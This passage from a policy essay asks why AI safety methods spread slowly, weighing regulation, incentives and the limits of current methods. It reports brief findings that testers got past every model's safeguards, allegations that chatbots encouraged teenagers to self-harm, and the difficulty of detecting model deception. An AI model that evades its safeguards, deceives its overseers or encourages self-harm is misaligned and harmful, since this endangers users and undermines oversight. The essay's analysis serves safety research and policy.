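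New models are not always harder to protect. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours from one generation of models to the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

### Less pressure from regulators and courts

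A company cannot normally sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, and a hospital can be liable for poor care. As of December 2026, American AI developers face weaker pressure from both regulation and liability.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says they center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California lets companies design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. The legislature weakened the bill after industry lobbying and dropped provisions on liability, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The six companies' accord with President Trump is voluntary. In *Trump, Johnson preview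 a new AI self-policing pact*, Gold and Talcott (2026) questioned how anyone would enforce it before the White House had released the text.

Congress is considering stronger measures, but none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so developers may face more pressure than the statutes impose. Another, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a separate October draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue. Strauss and colleagues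 mention lawsuits already brought against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

An AI institution modelled on NCATS would have less to offer as long as developers don't need approval. Remedies that create demand for safety, such as legal standards and large customers' contracts, therefore matter more.

Medicine also shows the limits of legal pressure. American hospitals were regulated and could be sued, yet for two decades most eligible women did not get steroids. A doctor who does what most other doctors do has little to fear from a court, even if common practice lags behind the evidence. New laws would therefore not remove the need to make safety methods usable and well known.

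### Three views of the bottleneck

People who want safer AI disagree about what is holding it back. Some think the main obstacle is translation, because good methods exist but the people who need them lack the time, the knowledge or an easy-to-use version. Gao and colleagues' survey of downstream developers and the success of Let's Encrypt both fit this view.

Others think the main obstacle is incentives. ARI and its allies argue that technology companies cannot be allowed to set their own safety rules, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose. On this view, making tools easier to use will achieve little, because a company that gains nothing from a safeguard will not use it. Some services, for example, still produce fake nude images while their competitors refuse.

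The remaining view is that the methods are not good enough. Spelda and Stritecky argue that training on human ratings is good for making products but cannot guarantee safety, because people rate inconsistently, the system may learn the wrong lesson from the ratings, and nobody can test every harmful ability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. If this view is right, money would do more good funding research than promoting today's methods.

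Each view predicts something that researchers could check.

| Bottleneck | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Developers who get a free, ready-made safeguard and help with installing it still use it a year later, though nothing else has changed | They turn it down or switch it off |
| Incentives | Companies that already know a method and could use it adopt it only once a law, a lawsuit or a large customer gives them a reason | New legal or commercial pressure makes no difference to what they use |
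| Methods | Safeguards fail against independent attackers even at companies that have installed them well | The best-protected systems hold, and the others fail only where they lack the same safeguards |

The result of the first test needs careful interpretation, because a developer might switch off a safeguard either because it brought no profit or because it didn't work. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the developer and test the safeguard themselves.

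The British institute's findings give some support to all three views. Its testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried, which suggests that even the best methods are inadequate. But protection varied between companies, so some could do better with existing methods. The findings do not show whether those companies lacked the skill or the motive.

Spelda and Stritecky also set a very high standard. Doctors do not need a guarantee that a treatment will work before they use it, and steroids were worth giving even though some treated babies still died. Their objection is stronger where a single failure could be catastrophic.

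The main obstacle probably differs from one harm to another. For fake nude services, it seems to be incentives. For a small firm with a badly protected chatbot, it is probably translating research into practice. For detecting deception by a highly capable model, it seems to be the methods, since nobody has one reliable enough to use.

### The case against haste

Adopting a weak method can be worse than adopting none if people trust it too much. Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies' alignment and testing routines have made their safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators, even though the underlying tools cannot support the guarantees people want.

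Suppose 100 new models have a dangerous fault. Close human supervision prevents harm from 80 of them, so 20 do damage. A new test then finds 50 of the 100 faulty models before release. If developers use the test and keep the supervision, and the two work independently, only 10 models do damage. If they drop the supervision because their models have passed the test, 50 do damage, even though the test is just as accurate.

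A method can also be hard to remove once a law or standard requires it. Companies may install a weaker version than the one researchers tested, as they did with control-flow integrity, but still rely on the original results.

Waiting for stronger evidence also has risks, which is the other half of the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI. Companies will keep releasing models in the meantime, so holding back an imperfect safeguard may leave those models with none.

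How long developers should wait before adopting a method depends on what it would replace. They could add a promising method to existing protections early, but wait until independent attackers have tried to defeat it before counting it as evidence that a model is safe.
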